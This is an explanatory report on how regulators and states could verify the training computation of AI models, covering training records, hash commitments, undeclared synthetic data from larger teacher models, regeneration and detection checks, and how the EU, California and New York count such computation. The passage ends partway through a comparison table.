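# Verifying training data to detect hidden computation in AI training runs

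## Training computation, training records and the ways they can disagree

Several AI laws and treaty proposals attach duties to a model according to how much computation its developer used to train it. The developer normally reports that amount. A government can check the report by asking about the training data, because the size of the data and the size of the model together give a good estimate of the computation used. But this estimate can miss some of the computation even when the data look ordinary. For instance, a larger model may have used a lot of computation to generate the data, or the developer may have trained on more data than it disclosed.

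### What a training run computes

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training usually starts from random weights and repeats a short cycle. The model predicts each token in a batch of training text from the tokens before it, and a score called the loss measures how far off the predictions were. The software then calculates which way to change each weight to lower the loss, changes all the weights slightly, and takes the next batch. A large run repeats this cycle many thousands of times. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run.

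The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights on every token, two rules of thumb are standard:

- computation for training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- computation for generating text ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Generating text takes about two operations per weight for each token, because the chip multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum. Training does the same and then works backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes about six operations per weight for each token. A token that the model sees twice during training counts twice. Both estimates omit some smaller amounts of computation, such as comparing tokens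 with one another in very long texts.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for 18,000 updates on batches of 491,520 tokens, or about 8.8 billion tokens in total. Six times 124 million times 8.8 billion gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the training. Generating the same amount of text with the same model would take about a third as much, 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) puts the training of GPT-3 at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 48,000 times the GPT-2 run, and gives the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, a single chip would finish the GPT-2 run in under two hours and GPT-3 in about ten years, though real chips run below their theoretical speed, often by a lot.

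A verifier who has the finished model can count its parameters, but can't determine the number of training tokens as easily from the weights. The estimate of total training computation therefore depends largely on the developer's account of the data.

### Why a regulator or a rival state would want the total

Training computation is a convenient trigger for rules because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and a developer can plan the amount before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Shavit lists rules that would require developers to report large runs, and rules that would ban the riskiest runs or require approval for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds the possibility of testing a model for dangerous abilities each time its training passes another fixed amount of computation.

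Training computation is only a rough measure of a model's abilities. Shavit concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict from a model's scale which abilities it will have. Better algorithms and faster chips also make any fixed amount of computation cheaper every year and let developers do more with it, so Baker and colleagues doubt that a limit based on computation could hold indefinitely. They think it would be useful for watching the most advanced models while others prepare defences.

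The total also matters for agreements between states. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. Each state knows that it would lose ground if it kept to such a limit while its rival secretly exceeded it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who would both gain from cooperating fail to do so because neither can rely on the other. They note that new ways of checking missiles at the end of the Cold War widened the range of treaties that the two sides could realistically sign. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, make the same case for the United States and China today, but caution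 that the available methods differ a good deal in maturity.

The US and China have not yet agreed to limit training runs. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported in September that the two governments would open regular talks. After the November summit in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

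### The developer and the verifier

Shavit describes two parties. The developer trains a model and makes claims about the training run, and the verifier checks those claims. (The technical papers call them Prover and Verifier.) In domestic oversight, the verifier is a regulator, who can order a company to keep records and punish it for false ones. In international oversight, the verifier is another government or an international body, and the developer may have a state's money and hackers behind it. Harack and colleagues note that under some agreements each state acts as both developer and verifier.

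Shavit assumes that the verifier faces a "covert adversary", an idea borrowed from cryptography. This is a developer that might gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Choi and colleagues make the same assumption. A check with a good chance of exposing such a developer is enough to deter it, even if detection is not certain. But a check can at best give warning if a government does not mind exposure or leaves the agreement. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as auditors do.

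A developer with enough at stake might spend more on faking its account of a training run than on the training itself. Shavit imagines a developer willing to pay double for a forbidden run that goes undetected. The verifier therefore needs fakes to be too expensive for any developer to afford, not just more expensive than honest training.

Secrecy complicates verification because training data, weights and settings are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. A company will resist showing them to a regulator, and even more to a foreign government. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can see everything, but most proposals for actual use have to assume more limited access.

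According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier must confirm that the developer accurately declares how it uses its chips and that those uses are within the rules. It must also confirm that there are no large undeclared uses. Evidence about training data helps mainly with the first task, but also with the second, because chips that are busy with declared work cannot be doing anything else.

### The training record

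The evidence is a training record, which the papers call a training transcript. It is the developer's own account of the run, detailed enough for someone else to repeat the run. Shavit describes nearly the same contents as Choi and colleagues.

The record holds the training data in the order in which the run used them. Each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so the same texts in another order lead to different weights. The record also holds the code and settings, which specify the model's design, the loss, the rule for updating the weights, and sometimes details of the chips and software. It includes the random seeds, which are short numbers from which software generates all its "random" choices, such as the starting weights or the shuffling of the data. Anyone who has a seed can reproduce those choices. Finally, the record contains checkpoints. Choi and colleagues saved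 one every 1,000 updates in the GPT-2 run, which divided the run into 18 segments. A single checkpoint of a large model can fill terabytes.

With all this information, a second party could repeat the training and get almost the same weights. The match wouldn't be exact, because chips introduce tiny numerical differences that grow during the run. Cost is a bigger obstacle than these differences. Choi and colleagues note that a government that checked every run by repeating it would need to spend as much on computation as all the developers together.

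The record also gives the total computation, since the formula needs only the number of parameters, from the code, and the number of tokens, from the data. To report a false total convincingly, a developer needs either a false record or a true record of only part of the work. A spoofed record is one that passes as genuine but does not describe the run that produced the model. A developer can easily make a crude one by presenting the finished weights as the random starting point and claiming that no training has happened yet.

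### What a hash proves

A developer that will not hand over its training record can still give the verifier a way to detect later changes to it. The developer runs the files through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and gives the verifier only the string. This is called a commitment. The same file always produces the same string, changing even one letter produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. The verifier can't work out the file's contents from the string, although it could test a guess if the file were short or predictable. The developer can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into the file before hashing it.

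The developer may later open the file for inspection, perhaps on a trusted cluster, which is a small, isolated set of computers that both sides accept. The verifier then hashes the file again and compares the result with the original string. If they match, the file hasn't changed since the developer committed to it. If the verifier recorded when it received the original string, it also knows that the file existed by that date.

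The developer can use a Merkle tree to reveal one document and prove that it belongs to the committed set while keeping the rest hidden. To build the tree, the developer hashes each document separately, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. Choi and colleagues suggest this method for training data.

A matching hash doesn't show where the file came from or that anyone trained a model on it. A developer can invent a record, hash it and reveal it a year later, and the hashes will match. They will also match if the developer commits to a genuine dataset but never trains on it. In Shavit's scheme, the hashed record is therefore a claim that still needs testing.

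Shavit proposes that developers commit to their data and settings before training begins, when they do not yet know what weights the run will produce. This prevents them from tailoring the data afterwards to fit those weights. He adds that it is not obvious how to extend this to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from data generated only during the run.

### Five forms of discrepancy

A training record can differ from the actual work in two ways. The developer may have done more work than it recorded, so the recorded total is too low. Or it may have done less than it declared, in which case the declared work can hide other computation, because the record shows chips as busy when they are free to do something else. The table lists five forms of disagreement and names the check researchers have proposed for each.

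| Discrepancy | What the record misses or misstates | Consequence | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream computation carried in by data | Work spent on making or selecting the data before the run | Total understated | Tracing where the data came from |
| Undeclared data added to the run | Further text on which the model also trained | Total understated | Segment retraining |
| Earlier training hidden in the starting weights | Updates made before the declared start | Total understated | Starting weights generated from a declared seed |
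| Precomputed results placed in the data | Results that the declared training did not produce | Cover for other work; the earlier work also goes uncounted | Inspection of data and code |
| Declared work padded or never done | Operations that the developer claimed but did not run or need | Cover for other work; declared total too high | Compute accounting and inspection of code |

With upstream computation, the record can accurately list the training texts, their order and the training settings, but it omits the computation used to produce the texts. If an undeclared model of the same size had generated the 8.8 billion tokens in the GPT-2 example, this would have added 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to the declared 6.5 × 10¹⁸, and a larger model would have added proportionately more. Whether the developer has misreported anything depends on which computation it is required to count.

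Adding undeclared data makes the training record itself false. If the developer of that small model had trained on 50% more text than it declared, the true total would have been about 9.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Segment retraining, which repeats the training between two neighbouring checkpoints, can expose the difference because the declared data alone do not produce the declared weights. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer might also leave out some declared text to make room for undeclared text. The record would then give the right amount of training but the wrong content, which matters little for a rule about computation but a great deal for a rule about, say, weapons data.

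Earlier training is hidden mostly in a run's starting weights. Shavit describes a developer who reports one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights the last one produced. If a rule applied above 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the small run would exceed the threshold, but three reported runs of 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would each stay below it. He proposes requiring developers to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a public random-number generator, so that the verifier can reproduce them. Developers also routinely and legitimately continue training existing models, and the records for those runs have to cover the earlier training as well.

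Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of precomputed results but do not report an instance. In this scenario, the declared code appears to train a model, but it only copies out results that were already stored in the "data". Very little of the declared computation takes place, and the earlier work that produced the results is missing from the record. Baker and colleagues propose inspecting both the data and the code for content that does not belong in ordinary training.

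A developer can hide computation by padding its training records or inventing work, because this distorts compute accounting, the comparison between what a data centre could have computed and what its declared work explains. Suppose a data centre could have done 100 units of work and the developer declares 90. The verifier sees a gap of 10, but if 30 of the declared units never ran, the developer really had 40 units available for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues describe several ways this could happen, including counting the same job more than once and declaring code full of useless operations that never run. They propose checking for duplicate declarations and inspecting the code, and they expect the unused code to be harder to detect. Overstated training might also matter to customers, and Choi and colleagues mention model providers who claim more training data than they used.

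## Synthetic data written by an undeclared larger model

A developer can train a small model, the student, on text written by a much larger model, the teacher. The student's training record then leaves out the teacher's computation, which can be most of the total used to produce the student.

### How a teacher's computation reaches a student

In the simplest case, the developer sends the teacher a question and saves the answer, and the student learns to predict that answer token by token. Many recent models also write out their intermediate steps before they answer. These reasoning traces are often much longer than the answers, and developers train on them too. In the usual method, described in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026), the teacher attempts problems with known answers, the developer discards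 every attempt that ends in a wrong answer, and the student trains on the rest. The discarded attempts also use computation, but they don't appear in the dataset.

A teacher can also rewrite existing documents, for instance by turning a web page into a maths problem or a list of questions and answers. The facts then come mostly from the page and the arrangement from the teacher.

A dataset that a teacher model has labelled and filtered may contain no machine-written text. The teacher grades each document and the developer keeps those with high grades, so the teacher's computation still determines which documents the student sees. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used web pages that a filter built with the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3 had scored from 0 to 5 for educational value.

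Training on a teacher's text gives the student less information than training on the teacher's full output probabilities. At each position, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which had about 128,000 tokens for the students that Niklaus and colleagues trained. The text records only the token that the software picked. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match all the probabilities, so it also learns how likely the other tokens were. According to the research group Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the computation.

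Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, notes that developers can't use this form of distillation with a commercial model accessed through an API (an online interface for sending requests to a model), because the provider does not expose the necessary probabilities. Kajitsuka and colleagues note that models from different families often divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be matched directly. "Distillation" today therefore mostly means training on text the larger model has written.

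The distinction matters to a verifier because full probabilities are hard to overlook in a training record. At two bytes each, the probabilities for a trillion tokens would fill about 250 petabytes, so a developer would have to store only the largest few or run the teacher alongside the student. Either way, the training code needs a step that uses the probabilities, whereas training on the teacher's text needs no special code.

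### An ordinary practice

Most developers who use synthetic data have nothing to hide. They use it mainly because the supply of high-quality human text no longer keeps up with the computation available for training, according to *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of 20 trillion tokens, 17 trillion of which were used to train the model. Over 8 trillion synthetic tokens were made for the mixture, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text. A separate company, DatologyAI, generated the synthetic text, so a developer may know where its data came from only through a supplier. Niklaus and colleagues released FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens, and cite an earlier project, Nemotron-CC, that rewrote two trillion.

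Companies also distil their own models. Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) gives the example of Google's fast, cheap Gemini Flash models, which learn from larger Gemini models. Toner adds that academics routinely distil commercial models, and that companies largely accept this if the result doesn't compete with their products.

In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own models. Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax, which accounted for nearly all of the exchanges, obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning dataset of the open model Olmo 3. Toner thinks training on competitors' outputs gives Chinese developers at least some benefit, but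 considers it unlikely to be the main reason they keep pace with American companies.

### What the generation costs

Since writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it about 6, a student that trains once on everything the teacher wrote has this ratio:

- generation ÷ student's training ≈ teacher's parameters ÷ (3 × student's parameters)

The undeclared computation exceeds the declared computation when the teacher is more than three times the student's size. A teacher with 10¹² parameters uses about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write 10¹² tokens. Training a student with 10¹⁰ parameters once on those tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 33 times less.

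If the developer keeps only one sample in four, the teacher has to write 4 × 10¹² tokens, which takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 133 times the compute used to train the student. Rewriting takes extra compute because the teacher must first process the original text, which uses roughly as much compute per token as writing. Filtering can take even more. If the same teacher grades 10¹³ tokens of human text so that the developer can keep the best tenth, it uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP without writing any of the student's training data.

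The ratio is lower if the student trains on the data more than once. Four passes mean four times as much training, which reduces the factor of 33 to about 8. The ratio is also lower if the larger model uses only some of its weights for each token, as many large models do, because only those weights count in the formula.

The next table applies the formula to datasets of real sizes, with two hypothetical teachers and the same hypothetical student.

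| Dataset | Tokens | FLOP to write, teacher of 10⁹ parameters | FLOP to write, teacher of 10¹² parameters | FLOP to train a student of 10¹⁰ parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 fine-tuning set | 20 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Claude exchanges, Moonshot and MiniMax (estimate) | 150–400 billion | 3–8 × 10²⁰ | 3–8 × 10²³ | 0.9–2.4 × 10²² |
| FinePhrase | 486 billion | 1 × 10²¹ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 × 10²² |
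| Nemotron-CC, rewritten part | 2 trillion | 4 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Synthetic data for Trinity Large | 8 trillion | 1.6 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²³ |

The size of a dataset tells a verifier very little about the compute used to write it unless the verifier also knows which model wrote it. Niklaus and colleagues made FinePhrase with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so writing it took about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. A trillion-parameter model would have used almost 600 times as much compute to write a dataset of the same length.

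### How much of the teacher belongs to the student

If the teacher was trained on 2 × 10¹³ tokens, its training took about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 60 times as much as writing the trillion tokens and 2,000 times as much as training the student. Epoch AI argues that the total should include training the teacher and generating the data as well as training the student, but that most policies count only the student's training. Laws differ on how they treat computation used to produce data, as the next section explains.

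Counting the teacher's entire training compute toward each student makes some sense if the total is meant to indicate the student's capabilities. It doesn't work for compute accounting, because if one teacher had ten students, its training would be counted ten times. A regulator could instead divide the teacher's training compute in proportion to how many of its tokens each student receives. If the teacher writes 10¹⁵ tokens in its lifetime and a thousandth of them go to this student, the student's share is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, still twice the compute of its own training. But nobody knows the lifetime token total while the teacher is still in use.

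*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to dividing the teacher's training computation among its uses. It studies students that learn from a teacher's probabilities, and finds that distillation beats ordinary training, up to a certain amount of computation, when the teacher already exists or will serve many students. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, it does better to train the student directly. Teachers should therefore normally have other uses, though a developer might accept the waste to stay below a legal threshold.

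If the teacher is someone else's model, the student's developer ran none of this computation on its own chips. A verifier would find every chip the developer owns accounted for, and the developer would look like an ordinary customer in the provider's records. Interconnects describes distillation through an API as a shortcut to more computation, especially for companies that have money but can't get chips. It is also cheap. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) puts the price of generated text at a few dollars per million tokens, so a trillion tokens would cost a few million dollars. A payment of that size should at least appear in the developer's accounts.

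### How much ability the data carry

The experiments suggest that how much a larger teacher improves its student depends on what the teacher does. If larger teachers always produced much better students, hidden data generation would make training computation useless as a measure of ability.

A large teacher model seems to add little when it is only rewriting existing text. Niklaus and colleagues had models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters turn web pages into maths problems, mixed the results half and half with original web text, and trained students of up to 6.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens of each mixture. The largest students averaged 14.4 on twelve benchmarks with the smallest teacher, 16.9 with a one-billion-parameter teacher, and 16.7 with the 27-billion-parameter teacher, which needs 27 times as much computation per token as the one-billion-parameter teacher. The style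 of rewriting mattered more. Of eight styles from earlier projects, only one clearly beat a good collection of ordinary web text, and several did worse.

A more demanding style, in which the model plans before rewriting, did improve when the teacher grew from one to four billion parameters. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also found that gains eventually stop rising as the teacher becomes more capable, but that larger students benefit more from the same synthetic data. Results from students this small may therefore understate what a large model would gain.

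Reasoning traces can carry more of the teacher's ability. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), students learned to carry out tasks on websites from records of a teacher doing so. They completed 41.5% of test tasks when the records included the teacher's full reasoning and 33.6% when the researchers removed it. They completed only 26.8% when the researchers cut off each passage of reasoning after 250 characters, perhaps because the students learned to stop in mid-thought. A teacher with a larger thinking budget did not write longer visible reasoning. The researchers suspect that it did more of its thinking internally and wrote out a summary. If so, a verifier who judges by the length of the text can underestimate the computation behind it, even when they know which teacher wrote it.

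Training on reasoning can also make students worse. Kajitsuka and colleagues trained students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on larger and smaller teachers' solutions to maths problems, and most of the students became worse at maths. Earlier studies had missed this decline because they compared students only with one another after training. The researchers then chose, from a collection of reasoning puzzles, 15 tasks on which the teachers far outperformed the students. Training consistently improved the students on 11 of these tasks in one comparison and 10 in another. When one teacher was much better than the other, its students did as well as the other teacher's students or better. Kajitsuka and colleagues attribute this mainly to the number of training examples, because a stronger teacher solves more problems and so supplies more examples.

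Interconnects reports that researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs make a student worse for no obvious reason. A rule that added the teacher's FLOP to the student's would therefore account for the computation more fully, but it would not necessarily predict the student's capabilities better.

### Regenerating a sample of the data

Hashes and segment retraining don't reveal a hidden teacher, because the student did train on the synthetic text. The verifier needs evidence about where the text came from.

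Baker and colleagues describe data tracing, in which the developer shows the origin of a random sample of its data and, for synthetic data, produces the program that generated it. They separately propose that a verifier rerun a model on a random sample of its declared inputs. Combining the two gives the strongest available check. Before the inspection, the developer commits to the generating model's weights and, for each synthetic document, to the prompt, settings and random seed. The verifier then picks documents at random, runs the declared model on a trusted cluster and compares its output with the text in the training record.

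The seed matters because a model normally picks each token partly at random. *EigenAI* (2026) treats a model's output as a fixed function of the model, chip design, prompt, seed and settings, so if these are all the same, the text should match character for character.

Reproducing a model's output exactly requires unusually strict control of the hardware and software. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which changes with how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers. A single different token can change the rest of the text.

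Their own method avoids this by never letting the text diverge. The verifier gives the model the claimed text and asks, at each position, which token the model would have picked next. With one widely used sampling method, the software adds a random number derived from the seed to the model's score for each token and picks the token with the highest sum:

- sum for a token = model's score + temperature × random number from the seed

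The temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of token. If the verifier's pick matches the token in the text, the mismatch is zero. Otherwise it is the difference between the two tokens' sums. Rounding produces a few small mismatches, while a different model produces more and larger ones. The verifier averages the mismatch over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs on different chips.

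Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, with about a million tokens for each configuration. When both sides used the same seed, over 98% of tokens matched. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly identified text from a copy of the right model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. It usually caught a wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens, though one model on mixed hardware needed a few thousand. They designed the method for customers checking whether a provider is running the model they paid for, but the same calculation should work on training data. It would catch a developer that named a small teacher to hide a large one, because the small model, run with the declared seed, would keep picking tokens that differ from those in the data.

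A matching seed is essential here. Some other methods compare a model's internal calculations on a text with a stored summary of those calculations. Karvonen and colleagues note that a match between the two shows only that the model could have processed the text, because anyone can run a model over text from elsewhere and save the summary.

The check takes very little compute. If one document in a hundred has a falsely declared origin, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. At 1,000 tokens per document, the verifier would process 300,000 tokens, about one three-millionth of the work of generating a trillion tokens. The verifier would also need to rerun discarded drafts to learn how many the developer generated for each one it kept.

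### When regeneration is impossible

Many existing datasets probably come without seeds. For these, the verifier can measure only the text's average likelihood under the named model. Detecting some substitutions this way takes 5 to 10 times as many tokens as checking with a seed. Karvonen and colleagues also showed that changing the temperature could make a compressed model's average look right, in which case only the check with a seed caught the substitution. Requiring developers to save seeds would fix this for future data. Karvonen and colleagues have not yet tested the method with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts text for a large one to accept or reject.

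The verifier also needs the teacher's weights. A developer can keep the weights of its own retired models in a few terabytes of storage, and a rule could require this, but it doesn't have the weights of another company's closed model. That company could run the check itself or supply a cryptographic proof with the text. *Sable* (2026) describes a proof that a particular set of hidden weights produced particular tokens. Both options need the owner's cooperation, and a developer that obtained the text through fraudulent accounts would have good reason not to ask for it.

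Editing the teacher's outputs can also make them harder to verify. If a program shortened or combined them, the verifier can rerun the program. But if a person revised them, or a second model did so without a saved seed, the verifier can't regenerate the final text, so the developer would also have to keep the original drafts.

Regeneration can't help when a developer claims that people wrote the text. In that case, Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer point to the text's position in a large public dataset or name the third party that supplied it. They caution that these sources may be compromised. A supplier might have used a model without saying so, and public datasets now contain a lot of machine-written text. If the same text appears in a public archive from before 2022, a modern model almost certainly didn't write it.

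### Detecting machine-written text

Detectors that estimate whether a machine wrote a text could help the verifier decide which claims of human authorship to investigate. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested such detectors on Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of its pages with enough text to analyse contained text that AI had written or edited. An honest developer that trained on the recent web would therefore have a lot of machine-written text in its data.

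Visokay and colleagues set their detectors so that they wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written texts in a test collection. On real pages from before 2022, when there was almost no machine-written text, their main detector flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. It caught 72% of fully machine-written texts in a large English test set but only 36% in other languages. A second detector did about as well in English but caught only 15% in other languages.

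A commercial detector, Pangram 4, was much better. It flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and caught 71% of the non-English machine-written texts. In English, it missed 36% of the machine-written texts that the main detector had missed and 4% of those the main detector had caught, or about 13% overall. But much of the test material came from models from 2023, so these figures may not hold for text from current models.

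Given the main detector's error rates, individual results would be weak evidence. If machines wrote 10% of a collection of English pages, the detector would flag about 11% of the pages, and more than a third of those would be human-written. The detector would be more useful for whole datasets. If a developer described its data as an ordinary web crawl and detectors flagged most of it, the verifier would have good reason to ask for an explanation. But the verifier can't tell from flags alone how large the model that wrote the text was, and it needs the model's size to calculate how much computation was used to generate the text.

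A student model may contain evidence of which teacher wrote its training data. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen et al., 2026) compares a student with an earlier version of the same model. The method collects text from several possible teachers and measures how much the student's probability of producing each teacher's text increased between the two versions. The largest increase points to the teacher. A verifier with a training record would already have earlier checkpoints to compare, but the paper tests the method only on fine-tuning existing models, not on training from scratch.

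One study trained 24 students from known teachers and kept the 19 that had improved. Its method picked the right teacher from four candidates essentially every time. It also identified the teacher of seven publicly released models from ten candidates, but failed on all seven when given only the teacher's final answers without its reasoning. With heavily customised prompts, the method was right for half the students, and a refinement raised this to three-quarters. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) likewise identified a student's teacher only "to some extent".

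It was harder to tell whether any of the candidates was the student's teacher. When Rawat and colleagues calibrated their test without one of the three teachers and then removed that teacher from the list of candidates, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. A secret in-house teacher would also be missing from the list, since the verifier would have no text from it to compare. The chips used to run it would be harder to hide than the model itself, because writing the trillion tokens in the earlier example would keep 1,000 H100s busy for at least 23 days, and the developer would have to account for that time.

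## How the EU, California and New York count computation spent on data

The EU counts the computation used to generate a model's private synthetic data. California's law doesn't mention this computation, and New York has adopted California's definition. A model with the same accurate training record can therefore be above the legal threshold in one place and far below it in another.

### The European Union

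The main threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training computation. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against cyberattack. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, counts computation spent on pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward the threshold.

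The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that, as a general rule, developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If they train on private synthetic data, they must also count the computation used to generate samples they threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. The guidelines don't mention a teacher that only grades human text, but the general rule should cover it. In the previous section's example, the grading alone would use twice as much computation as the threshold.

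Developers don't have to count the training of teacher models used for distillation or of reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. These exceptions cover only training, so the general rule still seems to include the computation a teacher uses to produce text or probabilities for the student. Developers can also leave out failed experiments and safety tests. They don't have to count the computation used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, because they may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

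The treatment of distillation is less clear when the student is a smaller version of the teacher. The guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its main pre-training run as work on the same model, and they mention distillation as one reason it is hard to say where a model begins and ends. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's commentary, concludes that a smaller variant inherits the larger model's computation for the purpose of deciding whether the variant is a general-purpose model. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the exception for teachers. One way to do so is to apply the exception only to students with a large pre-training run of their own.

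Later fine-tuning by the same developer counts, even after release. Another company that fine-tunes the model takes on a developer's obligations only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third as much computation as the original training, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and may learn this before training begins. The notification gives the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and describes how the developer estimated it. Developers should make this estimate before the main run, and they often generate synthetic data even earlier, so they need records of computation done before the run.

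The European Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer who reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, without acting in bad faith. If a verifier found 20% more computation than the developer declared, the difference alone would not be evidence of deception.

Developers must also keep technical documentation on the model's design, training process, data, computation and energy use, give it to the EU's AI Office on request, and publish a summary of the training content. This documentation would help an inspector, but the European Commission does not list random seeds or discarded drafts among its required contents, and a verifier would need those to regenerate a sample of the data.

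The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

So far, the system depends heavily on developers' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter asking EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about computation. The letter came from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers.

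### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to the model.

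The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, discarded samples or distillation. On the most natural reading, a teacher model that writes a dataset in advance is not part of the student's "training run", so its computation doesn't count. But the definition lists things the total includes and excludes nothing, so a regulator could argue for a broader reading. Oddly, the narrow reading would probably count the computation a model uses to write thousands of practice answers during reinforcement learning, but not the computation a teacher uses to write the same answers beforehand for a stored dataset.

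The documents SB 53 requires are mostly about risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes written governance frameworks and safety incident reports, which would not help anyone check a computation total. The California Legislature's *SB 53* refers to an existing state law that requires generative AI developers to publish documentation about their training data. A verifier could compare that documentation with a confidential training record, but a description of the data does not show how much computation was used to make it.

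New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with a new one. The original covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computation to train. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's definition of a covered model. Synthetic data, discarded samples, distillation and fine-tuning should therefore have the same status in both states. Large developers will have to publish safety protocols that deal with risk, as California's frameworks do.

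### One developer under each rule

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 10¹² parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens and never releases it. The teacher generates four trillion tokens of synthetic text, and the developer keeps one trillion. The developer adds these to nine trillion tokens of human text, trains a student model with 10¹¹ parameters for one pass over the mixture, and releases the student. Later it fine-tunes the student with another 10²⁴ FLOP.

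| Work | FLOP | Counts in the EU? | Counts in California, and in New York from 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No | No |
| Writing the synthetic text that the developer kept | 2 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably not |
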